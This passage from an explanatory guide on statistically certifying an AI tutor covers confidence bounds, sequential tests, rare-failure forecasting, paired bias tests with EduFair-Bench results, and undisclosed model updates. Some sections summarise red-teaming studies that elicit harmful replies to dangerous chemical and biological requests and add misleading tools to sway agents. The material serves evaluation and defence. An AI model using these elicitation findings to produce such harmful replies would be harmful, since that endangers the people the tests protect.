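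Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, shows that a test with no failures quickly becomes weaker evidence as the failure rates being compared get smaller. If a system passes all 520 prompts in a test the size of the safety benchmark AdvBench, the result favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14. The same result favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. For that second pair of rates, a single failure among the 520 prompts would be stronger evidence, favouring 0.1% by a factor of 1.5.

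### Repeated problems

The formulas assume that the conversations are independent. Suppose the school instead picks 60 problems, runs each five times and finds no leaks. It has 300 conversations, but the tutor tends to handle the same problem the same way, so the fifth run adds less information than a new problem would.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results for one problem are. It is 0 if two runs of the same problem are no more alike than runs of different problems, and 1 if they always agree. With m runs per problem, dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

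design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 300 conversations then count as about 100, and the upper bound rises from 1.0% to about 3%. More repeats would barely help, because each problem counts as at most 1/ρ conversations, here two, however many times the school runs it. The 60 problems therefore count as at most 120 conversations, so the bound cannot fall below about 2.5%.

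Correlations of this size occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers counted as about 407 independent ones. Repeated grading can be even more redundant. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item in one benchmark ten times, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, so having a judge grade every conversation ten times would be mostly wasted effort.

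The best remedy is to use a new problem for each conversation. If the school has to repeat problems, it can't estimate ρ from a test that finds no leaks, because the results don't vary. The usual correction, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for related questions, is a clustered standard error, but this is zero when there are no leaks. A cautious alternative is to count each problem as one trial that fails if any of its five runs leaks. Sixty clean problems then give a bound of 4.9%.

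If the certificate covers only the 60 problems tested, weighted equally, and the runs are otherwise independent, 300 clean conversations still support the 1.0% bound even though problems are repeated.

### Several claims and early stopping

A school might want separate certificates for algebra, geometry, statistics, physics and chemistry. If each claim is made at 95% confidence and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 77%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% risk of error equally among the claims, so that each is made at 99% confidence. The chance that any of the five is wrong is then at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. With 300 clean conversations in each subject, this raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1.0% to 1.5%.

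The same problem arises when a school tests several tutors and certifies the best one. Suppose five tutors each leak slightly more than 3% of the time, and the school tests each with 99 conversations, the fewest that can support a 3% limit. The chance that at least one tutor shows no leaks in its test is about 22%. The school can again use 99% confidence for each tutor, or retest the winner with new conversations.

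Dividing the risk also gives a bound for a sample drawn separately from each kind of student. Earlier, the school ran 100 conversations with each of three kinds and got a weighted leak rate of 2.7%. For an upper bound, it can calculate one for each kind at 98.3% confidence, then weight those:

| Manner | Share of real conversations | Leaks in 100 | Upper bound | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
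| Follows the hints | 80% | 1 | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| Asks for the answer again | 18% | 5 | 11.9% | 2.1% |
| Presses hard | 2% | 50 | 61% | 1.2% |

The total is about 8%, so the school is far from certifying a 3% limit. Less cautious methods would give a somewhat lower figure. More than half of the total comes from the students who follow the hints, because they are so common that uncertainty about them matters most. The school should use most of its next conversations to test them, even though a search for failures would concentrate on the students who press hard.

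Stopping when the results look good also invalidates the bound. Suppose a tester runs 99 conversations, planning to certify the 3% limit if there are no leaks. There is one leak, so the tester continues to 157 conversations, which is enough to certify the limit with one leak. If there are two by then, the tester continues to 208, which is enough with two. Each test would be valid if it were the only one planned. Together they give a tutor that leaks slightly more than 3% of the time three chances to pass, so it passes about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

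The tester can avoid this by fixing the number of conversations in advance. Otherwise, the tester needs a method that stays valid however often someone checks the results. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, uses an e-process, a running score that is unlikely ever to grow large if the claim under test is false. A simple version for the school starts with a score of 1:

- For each clean conversation, multiply the score by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02.
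- For each leak, divide the score by 3.
- Certify a leak rate below 3% if the score reaches 20.

If the tutor leaks in exactly 3% of conversations, the average multiplier is 0.03 × 1/3 + 0.97 × 0.99/0.97, which is exactly 1. The score is like a gambler's money in a fair game, and its chance of ever growing twentyfold is at most one in 20. If the tutor leaks more often, the chance is even lower. The school can therefore check the score after every conversation and stop whenever it likes. However, this test takes longer, needing 147 clean conversations instead of 99, plus about 54 more for each leak.

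The choice of method greatly affects the upper limit on the leak rate when leaks are rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general formula for a bound that a tester can check at any time. After 300 conversations without a leak, the formula would give an upper limit of about 10%, because it uses the same margin for rare failures as for common ones.

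### Frameworks that certify language models this way

*Lumos* can use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate its certified ranges. The tester writes the input population as a short program, which draws a new test case on each run.

In one application, *Lumos* certified two models that read images, using 200 samples of simulated road scenes per scenario. The question was whether a right turn was possible, and the road was clear in every scene, so the correct answer was always yes. For one model, Qwen2-VL, the certified range for the rate of correct answers was 78% to 88% at noon in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. Both certificates are sound, but the first gives no information about the model's behaviour in rain.

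*Lumos* also requires every tool used in the test to be stateless, meaning no run affects a later one, and immutable, meaning it behaves the same way throughout. A judge, for example, has to start each grading in a fresh session. The school has to apply these conditions to the tutor too. Its population includes accounts with memory on, where early conversations could change later replies, so 300 conversations on one test account would not be independent. The school would need a separate account for each conversation, with a history typical of its students. It also can't combine results from before and after an update to the tutor.

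In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) certified how AI agents choose among software tools, such as calendars or databases. They added misleading tools to the list, such as one labelled "[official]" that did nothing useful. In each round, a language model wrote new misleading tools based on the agent's last choice. The agent passed a trial only if it chose a suitable tool in all ten rounds. Choices within a trial depended on one another, but each trial started afresh, so 1,000 trials gave 1,000 independent results. The school's specification likewise counts whole conversations rather than replies.

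The four small open models that Yeon and colleagues tested chose a suitable tool at least 69% to 75% of the time when the misleading tools were absent. In the two hardest tests, the upper bound on passing a trial fell to about 20%, which is evidence of fragility. A certificate of reliability would need a *lower* bound on passing, which is equivalent to the school's upper bound on leaks.

Part of that fall is due to counting ten rounds as one trial. In the test with tools that falsely looked official, the bound was already 50% after one round. Yeon and colleagues note that a stronger generator of misleading tools might lower the bound further, and that the judge makes errors. Their guarantee covers the tools their generator produces, just as the school's guarantee covers the mix of students in its definition.

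### Audits that choose their own questions

Random sampling spends many queries on cases that reveal little, so several researchers have tried to reduce the number of queries an audit needs by using earlier results to choose later ones. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, an auditor that measures whether a closed model serves two groups of people equally well. In one case study, the model scored online comments for toxicity, and BAFA compared how reliably those scores ranked toxic comments above harmless ones for comments about different groups.

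BAFA trains small language models, called surrogates, to match the closed model's scores on the queries made so far. Many surrogates could fit those scores, so BAFA finds one with the largest gap between the groups and one with the smallest, and uses those two gaps as its upper and lower bounds. It then queries the closed model on the comments where the two surrogates' scores differ most, which rules out more surrogates and narrows the range.

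BAFA needed 144 queries on the comments to bring the average error below 0.02, while ordinary sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956, about 41 times as many. But Hartmann and colleagues had built that model with a large bias. In their other case study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini matched short biographies to occupations, and BAFA needed 340 queries while ordinary sampling needed 1,748, about five times as many. With a looser target of 0.05, BAFA needed 148 and ordinary sampling needed 212.

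Unlike the school's confidence bounds, these bounds depend on whether any surrogate can behave like the closed model. On the comments, the true gap was inside the range more than 95% of the time, but coverage was lower for GPT-4.1-mini, which differs greatly from the surrogates. For such cases, Hartmann and colleagues call the range "an operational proxy rather than a coverage guarantee". They accept that it can serve as a kind of certificate, but only for the chosen measure, on the audited data, at one point in time. They warn against reading it as proof that the system is fair or safe.

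The school could not easily use BAFA for leaks, because the method relies on a score for every input and a tutor returns only text. BAFA also needs a large pool of labelled examples and repeated training on specialised hardware. The school could still choose informative conversations, as BAFA does, but it could then no longer put the resulting count into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which assumes a random sample.

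### Failures rarer than the sample

Sampling can establish whether a failure rate is below 3%, but some failures matter even if they happen once in a million conversations. One example might be a tutor encouraging a distressed student to self-harm. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million conversations without a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) concerns probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, for which plain sampling is infeasible.

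Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more from each test message by measuring its elicitation probability. One reply shows only whether the model failed that time. The elicitation probability shows how close the message came to causing a failure, even if every reply in the test was acceptable. Their method then forecasts how risky the worst message will be in a much larger set:

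1. Draw a random sample of messages and measure each one's elicitation probability, p.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all messages that would score higher. For the tenth highest score of 1,000, S is about 1%.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to the point where S is 1/n, where n is the number of messages expected in real use. The score there is ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
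6. Convert the score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The line is straight if the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for extreme values such as the highest flood in a century. The method is therefore called Gumbel-tail extrapolation.

Suppose the school measures 1,000 messages. The riskiest has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply, and the tenth riskiest has a 0.1% chance. A line through just these two points gives a simplified version of the forecast:

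| Risk level reached by one message in | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 13% |

None of the 1,000 messages would usually produce a harmful reply, but one message in 100,000 is forecast to produce one about 13% of the time. Small risks also add up across messages. If each of a million messages has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

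Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 substances. They then made forecasts from small samples and compared these with the results from larger samples. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-case risk.

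Across all sample sizes, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have included some very large errors, although mostly between one very small probability and another. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A low forecast is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

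Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found worse results on real messages. They used chatbot prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

They identify two assumptions that can fail. One is that the highest scores stay close to a straight line well beyond the sample, and the other is that the sample includes the kinds of message that cause the worst failures. If none of the school's 1,000 messages comes from a student pretending to be a teacher, the line describes only the other students, and extending it won't predict what happens when someone tries that. Jones and colleagues didn't test cases where the messages in use differ from those in the sample. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until its failures become easier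 to forecast, which requires access to the weights.

The number of replies needed is another obstacle for an outsider. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a specific harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities, which takes a single pass through the model. A tester who sees only replies has to send each message many times and count the failures. Jones and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 100 to 500 replies per message, and the forecasts were still accurate. But testing 1,000 messages with 100 replies each takes 100,000 replies, which is feasible through an API but not by hand in a chat window. With only 100 replies per message, the tester also can't distinguish a 0.1% chance of failure from zero. The tester can save some effort by dropping messages that are unlikely to be among the ten riskiest.

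Repeating one message can nevertheless reveal failures that do not appear in a single reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took only its single most likely reply. When they drew 10,000 random replies to each request, at least one reply was harmful for 74% of the requests. The 74% depends heavily on the judge's accuracy, because a judge that wrongly flagged one clean reply in 10,000 would by itself produce a "harmful" reply for 63% of requests.

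Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 replies each time. They altered the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it failed more often, and sampled replies from the copy. They then weighted each reply by how likely the original was to write it, relative to the copy. If a harmful reply is 2,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original, it counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many replies.

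The method also showed that testing one wording of a request reveals little about the risk from other wordings. Llama-3.1-8B's chance of giving a harmful reply to one request was about one in 8 million, but with the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings it was 28%. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of the altered copy. They repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished replies that seem to be heading for a failure, but they still use the model's internal activity to identify those replies.

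All of these are estimates and could be too high or too low. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead calculate a guaranteed minimum for the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful reply. They search the tree of possible replies, using the model's internal activity to choose which branches to follow, and add up the probabilities of the harmful replies they find. The true probability can't be lower than this total, because any harmful replies they missed would only add to it.

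In a test of one prompt on Llama 3.2 3B, plain sampling found no harmful replies and put the probability of one between 0% and 5.2%. With the same amount of generated text, Nazeri and colleagues found a minimum probability of about four in 10 million. This proves that the model can fail on that prompt, but the failure rate could still be one in 20 replies or one in 2 million. A minimum cannot show that a model is safe. *BEAVER* also calculates a maximum, but it requires the probability of every possible next token.

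The methods therefore differ in what a closed service has to provide:

| Method | What it gives | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, as in *Lumos* and Yeon and colleagues | An upper or lower bound on a rate over a population | Replies only |
| BAFA | An approximate range for a gap between groups | A score for each input, plus labelled examples |
| Jones and colleagues | A forecast of the riskiest message in a larger set | Token probabilities, or many replies to each message |
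| Angell and colleagues | An estimate for one message | Weights |
| Liu and colleagues | An estimate of a rare failure's probability | Internal activity |
| Nazeri and colleagues | A certain minimum for one message | Token probabilities and internal activity |
| *BEAVER* | A certain minimum and maximum for one message | All token probabilities |

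## Testing consistency with paired inputs

A leak rate is an average, so it can hide unequal treatment. If half of a tutor's conversations are with students called Michael and half with students called Wei, an overall leak rate of 3% could mean 1% for the first group and 5% for the second. A tester can look for this by holding the same conversation twice, changing only the name, and comparing the results. The tester doesn't need to know the ideal reply to make this comparison.

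### Testing without an answer key

Software testers call this method metamorphic testing. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces it to a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu, who wanted to test programs without knowing the correct output. Terragni's simplest example is a program that squares numbers. A tester may not know the square of 48,317.09, but does know that −48,317.09 has the same square. If the program gives two different results, at least one is wrong.

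The rule about squares is a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a known way. The tester alters an input that way, runs the program on both versions and checks whether the outputs fit the rule. The tester can use one relation for millions of inputs, whereas an answer key needs a new entry for each.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) is a tool that automates such tests. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o had to say which features glaciers form, using only the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque", and to write "unknown" if it couldn't answer. It correctly wrote "unknown". When the tool added extra spaces to the text, GPT-4o wrote "cirque". Extra spaces shouldn't change an answer, so the tool could flag the pair without knowing which answer was right.

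### What tests of language models have found

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran the largest study of the method on language models, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers and implemented 36 of them, such as adding typing errors, replacing words with synonyms and inserting an irrelevant sentence. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all now more than two years old. The models answered questions about a passage, judged whether one sentence followed from another, rated how positive a text was, and identified how two people or things were related.

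On average, the two outputs broke the relation in 18% of the tests. The failure rate was 14% for GPT-4 and 21% for Hermes 2, but it varied far more between relations, from 0% to 80%.

Cho and colleagues read more than 900 of these failures and judged 62% to be real faults and the rest to be false alarms. If that share held for all the tests, the true failure rate would be about 11%. This estimate is rough because they checked equal numbers of failures from each relation, whether it failed often or rarely. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

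The most common cause of false alarms was a change to the input that altered its meaning. One type of test added spelling mistakes, and it made a question about Chile unclear by turning "capital" into "apitpul". In other cases, the two outputs differed but were both right. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, but the program that compared the two answers counted them as a contradiction.

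The failures could also have been due to chance. Cho and colleagues re-ran each of the roughly 99,000 failed pairs nine times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and 38% failed in five or fewer. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, since most pairs failed more often than not. But a tester who ran each pair once would miss many of the failures that occur less often, and the study did not re-run the pairs that had passed.

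More recent work covers newer models, though not tutors. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, tested four commercial services that read uploaded documents, including one that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave each service the same content in four formats (plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV) and asked it for a decision, such as the answer to a medical exam question. In 41% of cases, the decision differed between at least two formats.

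Comparing average scores would have missed some of this inconsistency. On the medical questions, the Claude service scored 55% with Markdown files and 57% with JSON files, but its decisions differed on 16% of the questions. It got some questions right only with Markdown and others only with JSON, and these differences nearly cancelled out in the averages.

The 41% also includes ordinary variation between runs. In the worst combination of service and format, only 11% of cases got the same decision three times in a row, even though Zhang and colleagues used the services' least random setting. Paired statistical tests still showed more errors with CSV files than with plain text. The school therefore has reason to test uploaded worksheets as well as typed problems.

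In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to eliminate false alarms by building relations from formal logic. They point out that changing "car" to "vehicle" in "My car has four wheels" changes what follows from the sentence, so a model is right to change its answer. They instead used logically equivalent rewordings, such as "All birds can fly" and "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". All six models they tested were still inconsistent on some pairs, and a check of sampled failures found few false alarms.

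Some recent models are more consistent, at least on particular tasks. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's ability to judge whether a rewritten program still behaved the same way changed little after harmless edits to the code. The paper limits this finding to the kinds of edit it tested.

### Relations for a tutor

Logic cannot establish that two students deserve the same hint, so the school has to write its own relations and justify them. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes how a relation that is too weak misses failures and one that is too strong raises false alarms.

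The relations should also apply to graded behaviour instead of wording, because two good hints may share almost no words. The school can compare leak verdicts, or the level of help on a scale like Kadir's, which runs from asking for the next step to giving a worked answer.

| Kind of relation | What the tester changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | The student's name | The leak verdict and level of help stay the same |
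| Direction | How long the student has been stuck | The student who has been stuck for longer gets at least as much help |
| Contrast | Whether the student's attempt is correct | The tutor treats the two attempts differently |

A good tutor would sometimes break each of these relations. For invariance, suppose a student learning French writes "je suis allé" ("I went"). This is correct if the student is called Michel, but a good tutor would tell a student called Marie to write "je suis allée". The name changes the right reply because it indicates the student's gender, and the participle has to agree with it. Algebra has no such rule, so the school can apply the relation there but not in every subject.

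To test direction, the tester might compare a student who is stuck after one hint with a student who is stuck after three. The second should get a more specific hint or, under the school's specification, a single worked step. But suppose the third failed attempt shows that the student can't subtract negative numbers. A good tutor might leave the equation and ask an easy question about −2 − 3. This would rank lower on the scale of help, although it is what the student needs.

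Direction is also awkward to test in a closed product's chat window, because the tutor writes its own earlier hints, so two conversations may differ in more than how long the student has been stuck. With a bare model behind an API, the tester can supply the whole earlier conversation and change only its length.

Other pairs should get different replies. Suppose one student goes from 3x = 15 to x = 5, and another goes from 3x = 15 to x = 12 by subtracting 3 instead of dividing by it. A tutor that replies "What would you do next?" to both has ignored the mistake. Requiring different replies therefore catches the tutor described earlier that never leaks because it gives everyone the same empty prompt. But a good tutor might ask both students "How did you get that?", since a correct answer can be a lucky guess. The school could allow for this by requiring a difference within the first three replies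 instead of in the first one.

### A worked example with 200 pairs

Suppose the school wants to know whether a student's name affects leaks. It chooses 200 algebra problems and holds three conversations about each, two with a student called Michael and one with a student called Wei. Nothing else about the student changes, and someone replaces the names before grading so they can't influence the grader. The table uses invented numbers to compare the first Michael conversation with each of the other two.

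| Result for each problem | Michael, then Michael again | Michael, then Wei |
|---|---|---|
| Both conversations leaked | 10 | 10 |
| Only the first leaked | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second leaked | 8 | 22 |
| Neither leaked | 174 | 160 |
| **Verdicts differed** | **16** | **30** |

The verdict differed in 15% of pairs when the name changed and in 8% when nothing changed. That 8% is the noise floor, the disagreement caused by the tutor's randomness and the grader's mistakes. If a tutor has a 10% chance of leaking on some problem, two identical conversations about it will get different verdicts 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). A tester who skipped the repeats might attribute all 30 differences to the name.

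Zheng and colleagues observe that studies of language models often run each input only once or a few times. They recommend repeating runs and testing for statistical significance, because a broken relation may reflect only ordinary variation between runs.

The school also wants to know whether the tutor leaks more to one of the two students. For this it can use the exact McNemar test, which looks only at the pairs whose verdicts differ. The 10 pairs in which both conversations leaked and the 160 in which neither did give no indication of which name gets more leaks. If the name made no difference, each of the other 30 pairs would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The test asks how often 30 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 8:

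p = 2 × [C(30, 0) + C(30, 1) + … + C(30, 8)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.016

C(30, k) means the same as in the Clopper–Pearson formula, and the factor of 2 accounts for uneven splits in either direction. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence that the tutor leaks more to Wei.

The p-value doesn't show how large the difference is. The tutor leaked in 32 of the 200 conversations with Wei (16%) and in 18 of those with Michael (9%), a difference of 7 percentage points. The pairs that differed give the same figure, since (22 − 8)/200 is 7%. Its standard error is √(30 − 14²/200)/200, or about 2.7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 12 points.

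The noise floor and the McNemar test can reveal different problems. If the 30 differences had split 15 to 15, the McNemar test would show no net difference, but the verdicts would still differ nearly twice as often as in the repeats. The tutor might favour Wei on some problems and Michael on others.

If the name was one of five relations tested, dividing the risk of error as before would require a p-value below 0.01, and 0.016 would not meet that threshold. The school should also use several names for each group, because a test with one name per group can show that the tutor treats Michael and Wei differently, but not why.

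This kind of test is much harder when leaks are rare. If a tutor leaks in 1% of conversations whatever the name, only about four of 200 pairs will have different verdicts. Even if all four went the same way, the p-value would be 0.125. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six in the same direction. If a tutor rarely leaks, the school would learn more by comparing something that varies in every conversation, such as the level of help in each reply.

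Finally, a test that finds no significant difference doesn't establish equal treatment. Suppose the name change had produced the counts in the first column, 8 in each direction. The estimated difference would be zero, with a confidence interval of about 4 points either way. The school could certify that changing Michael to Wei alters the leak rate by no more than about 4 points, but not that the change has no effect.

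### EduFair-Bench

Zhao and colleagues applied paired testing to tutors on a large scale. Their benchmark, *EduFair-Bench*, measures whether the quality of tutoring changes with the information a tutor has about a student's background.

The question bank contains 907 mathematics questions and up to 500 each in physics and chemistry. One language model, Llama-3.1-8B, plays the student every time. Its instructions describe a struggling, unmotivated student who makes mistakes and often asks for the answer. They stay the same in the main experiment, and only a sentence in the tutor's instructions changes, such as "This is a Grade 9 female student taking a math class." That sentence takes nine forms:

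- female or male;
- native-born or immigrant;
- English or another language as a first language;
- a low-income, middle-class or high-income family.

Each tutor held one conversation of up to ten turns for every combination of question and description, with nine descriptions per question. Because the question and the simulated student stayed the same, a systematic difference between conversations with different descriptions should come from the tutor. The five tutors were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, TutorRL-7B (Qwen2.5-7B with extra training in teaching), DeepSeek-R1-70B and GPT-5-mini. To save money, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini only 30% of the questions.

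A judge graded every tutor turn for the five behaviours described earlier, which include answer leakage and tone. The score for each behaviour was the share of turns that showed it. For each question, the researchers subtracted the score under one description from the score under the other, then applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones carry more weight. Their measure of the gap was the rank-biserial correlation:

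r = (sum of positive ranks − sum of negative ranks) / (sum of all ranks)

If three questions gave differences of +0.3, +0.2 and −0.1, their ranks would be 3, 2 and 1, and r would be (3 + 2 − 1)/6, or 0.67. An r of 0 means that the positive and negative ranks balance out, and 1 or −1 means that all the differences have the same sign. Zhao and colleagues treat an r above 0.10 or below −0.10 as large enough to matter.

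They conclude that cues about language and immigration produce larger gaps than cues about gender and income. The table gives the average size of the gap across the five behaviours, regardless of direction. The last column also averages over all 15 combinations of tutor and subject.

| Cue | Largest gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| First language | 0.28 (DeepSeek-R1-70B, physics) | 0.12 |
| Immigration | 0.22 (DeepSeek-R1-70B, physics) | 0.10 |
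| Family income | 0.18 (GPT-5-mini, physics) | 0.10 |
| Gender | 0.19 (GPT-5-mini, physics) | 0.08 |

The largest gaps support their conclusion. The averages support it for first language, but put immigration level with income.

The affected behaviours varied by subject. In mathematics, the largest gaps were in breaking a problem into steps and giving a clear next action. In physics and chemistry, every tutor had a gap of more than 0.10 in how gently it corrected mistakes. Gaps could also change direction between subjects, so a school can't assume that a result in physics applies to mathematics. With the two first-language descriptions, TutorRL-7B's value of r for recognising mistakes was −0.25 in mathematics but +0.40 in physics, which means the group it served better in mathematics was served worse in physics.

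More capable tutors weren't fairer. Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers describe as the weakest, had a gap above 0.10 in only one of 12 combinations of subject and cue, whereas Qwen2.5-7B had gaps that large in seven. Training a model to teach didn't solve the problem either. TutorRL-7B had smaller gaps than Qwen2.5-7B in tone in physics (0.16 versus 0.29) and in leakage in chemistry (0.05 versus 0.12), but larger gaps in recognising mistakes in mathematics and physics, and a larger overall gap for first language in all three subjects. The training seems to have narrowed some gaps and widened others, although this compares only two models.

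In a second experiment, the tutor's instructions identified the student only by name: Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon. This is closer to what a school could test, because an outsider can't edit a closed tutor's instructions but can have the student mention a name. Gaps averaged about 0.14 in physics and 0.07 in the other two subjects. Llama-3.1-8B, the steadiest tutor in the main experiment, reached a gap of 0.21 in physics when the name changed in both gender and ethnicity. Because the experiment used only one name for each combination of gender and ethnicity, it can't separate the effect of a group from the effect of a particular name.

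A third experiment gave the simulated student a gender and told the tutor either the same gender or the opposite one. Gaps were larger when the tutor was told the wrong gender in 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the bias comes from how the tutor handles the description rather than from the simulated student.

Some of the gaps in all three experiments may be noise. Each tutor had only one conversation per question and description, so the gaps can't be compared with the variation between repeated conversations. Because the direction of a gap is ignored, chance differences also can't cancel out. With GPT-5-mini's 150 physics questions, even a perfectly fair tutor would have an average gap of about 0.08 by chance, and more if many questions showed no difference. For a tutor that answered 500 questions, it would be about 0.04, so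 GPT-5-mini's gaps can't be compared directly with those of the other tutors.

The published confidence intervals don't resolve this. They are supposed to come from repeatedly resampling the data, which should give narrower intervals for larger samples. Instead, their width can be predicted almost exactly from the size of the gap. The interval is about ±0.10 for a gap of zero and about ±0.20 for a gap of 0.25, whether the tutor answered 150 questions or 907. Until someone explains this pattern, the intervals are a poor guide to which gaps exceed chance. The largest gaps, such as DeepSeek-R1-70B's −0.63 for recognising mistakes in physics when the first language changed, are still hard to attribute to chance.

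Zhao and colleagues write that the benchmark is "not intended as a certification of fairness", and a tutor that stays within its thresholds may still treat real students unequally. They also note that categories such as "immigrant" group together very different students, that the main experiment changes only one characteristic at a time, and that simulated students differ from real ones.

### Deciding which differences are justified

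Invariance tests can't detect a fault that affects both conversations in a pair equally. A tutor that gives every student the answer in its first reply would pass the name test, because it would give away the answer under both names in all 200 pairs and no verdict would differ.

Cho and colleagues measured how often paired tests miss wrong answers. Their test data included correct answers, so they could check whether a model's answer to the original input was right. In about 27% of all pairs, that answer was wrong but the pair still satisfied the relation. In another 10%, the answer was wrong and the pair broke the relation. The tests therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers to original inputs. But in about 11% of pairs, the original answer was right and the pair broke the relation. Checking only the original answers against an answer key would have missed these failures.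 The school likewise needs both a leak rate and a paired test, and it can use conversations drawn at random from its population as the first half of each pair.

Identical treatment can also be bad teaching. A student who is new to English may not know what "coefficient" means and may need the tutor to explain it. If the school's relation required identical replies whatever the student's first language, a tutor that explained the word only to this student would fail, while a less helpful one would pass. *EduFair-Bench* partly allows for this by treating some measures as neutral, such as the number of words in each turn. A difference in these measures shows that the tutor treats two groups differently, but not that either group is worse off.

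The school therefore has to decide in advance which differences it will accept. For algebra, its list might begin like this:

| What the tester changes | What may differ | What may not differ |
|---|---|---|
| The student's name | How the tutor addresses the student | Leaks, level of help, tone |
| The student's first language | Length of sentences, definitions of words | Leaks, difficulty of the mathematics |
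| The family's income | Nothing | Leaks, level of help, tone |
| The number of failed attempts | Level of help | Whether the tutor withholds the last step |

The entry for income is open to dispute, and the school could reasonably decide either way. Some might argue that students from poorer families should get more help from the tutor because they are less likely to have it at home. Others might respond that income is a poor guide to what a particular student knows, which the tutor can find out by asking. A tutor that gave more help to every low-income student would also do work that some of them could have done themselves.

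It should make that choice before anyone sees the results, because people can explain almost any gap afterwards. If the tutor breaks problems into smaller steps for immigrant students, for example, teachers may disagree about whether this shows support or low expectations.

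## Checking that the tested model is the one in use

The school's leak count and name test both describe the system that answered the testers, but parents will read the certificate as describing the system that answers their children. These can be different systems even when the company uses one name for both.

### What can differ under one name

| What can differ | Example | What the school can see |
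|---|---|---|
| Model version | The company replaces the model with a newer one | The model's name, if the product shows it |
| Compression | The company stores the weights with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run and alters some replies | Nothing |
| System prompt | A new line tells the tutor to show the solution after three requests | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |
| Filters | A new filter deletes final answers | Only the filtered reply |
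| Memory | A student's account holds months of chats, while the tester's is blank | Whether memory is on |
| Route | The tester uses the API and students use the app | Which route the tester used |

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that affects users but that the company does not disclose. They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine offered dated or numbered versions through their APIs, but only two published a central list of which dated version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek, for example, used the general name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering customers was the one in the company's safety documents.

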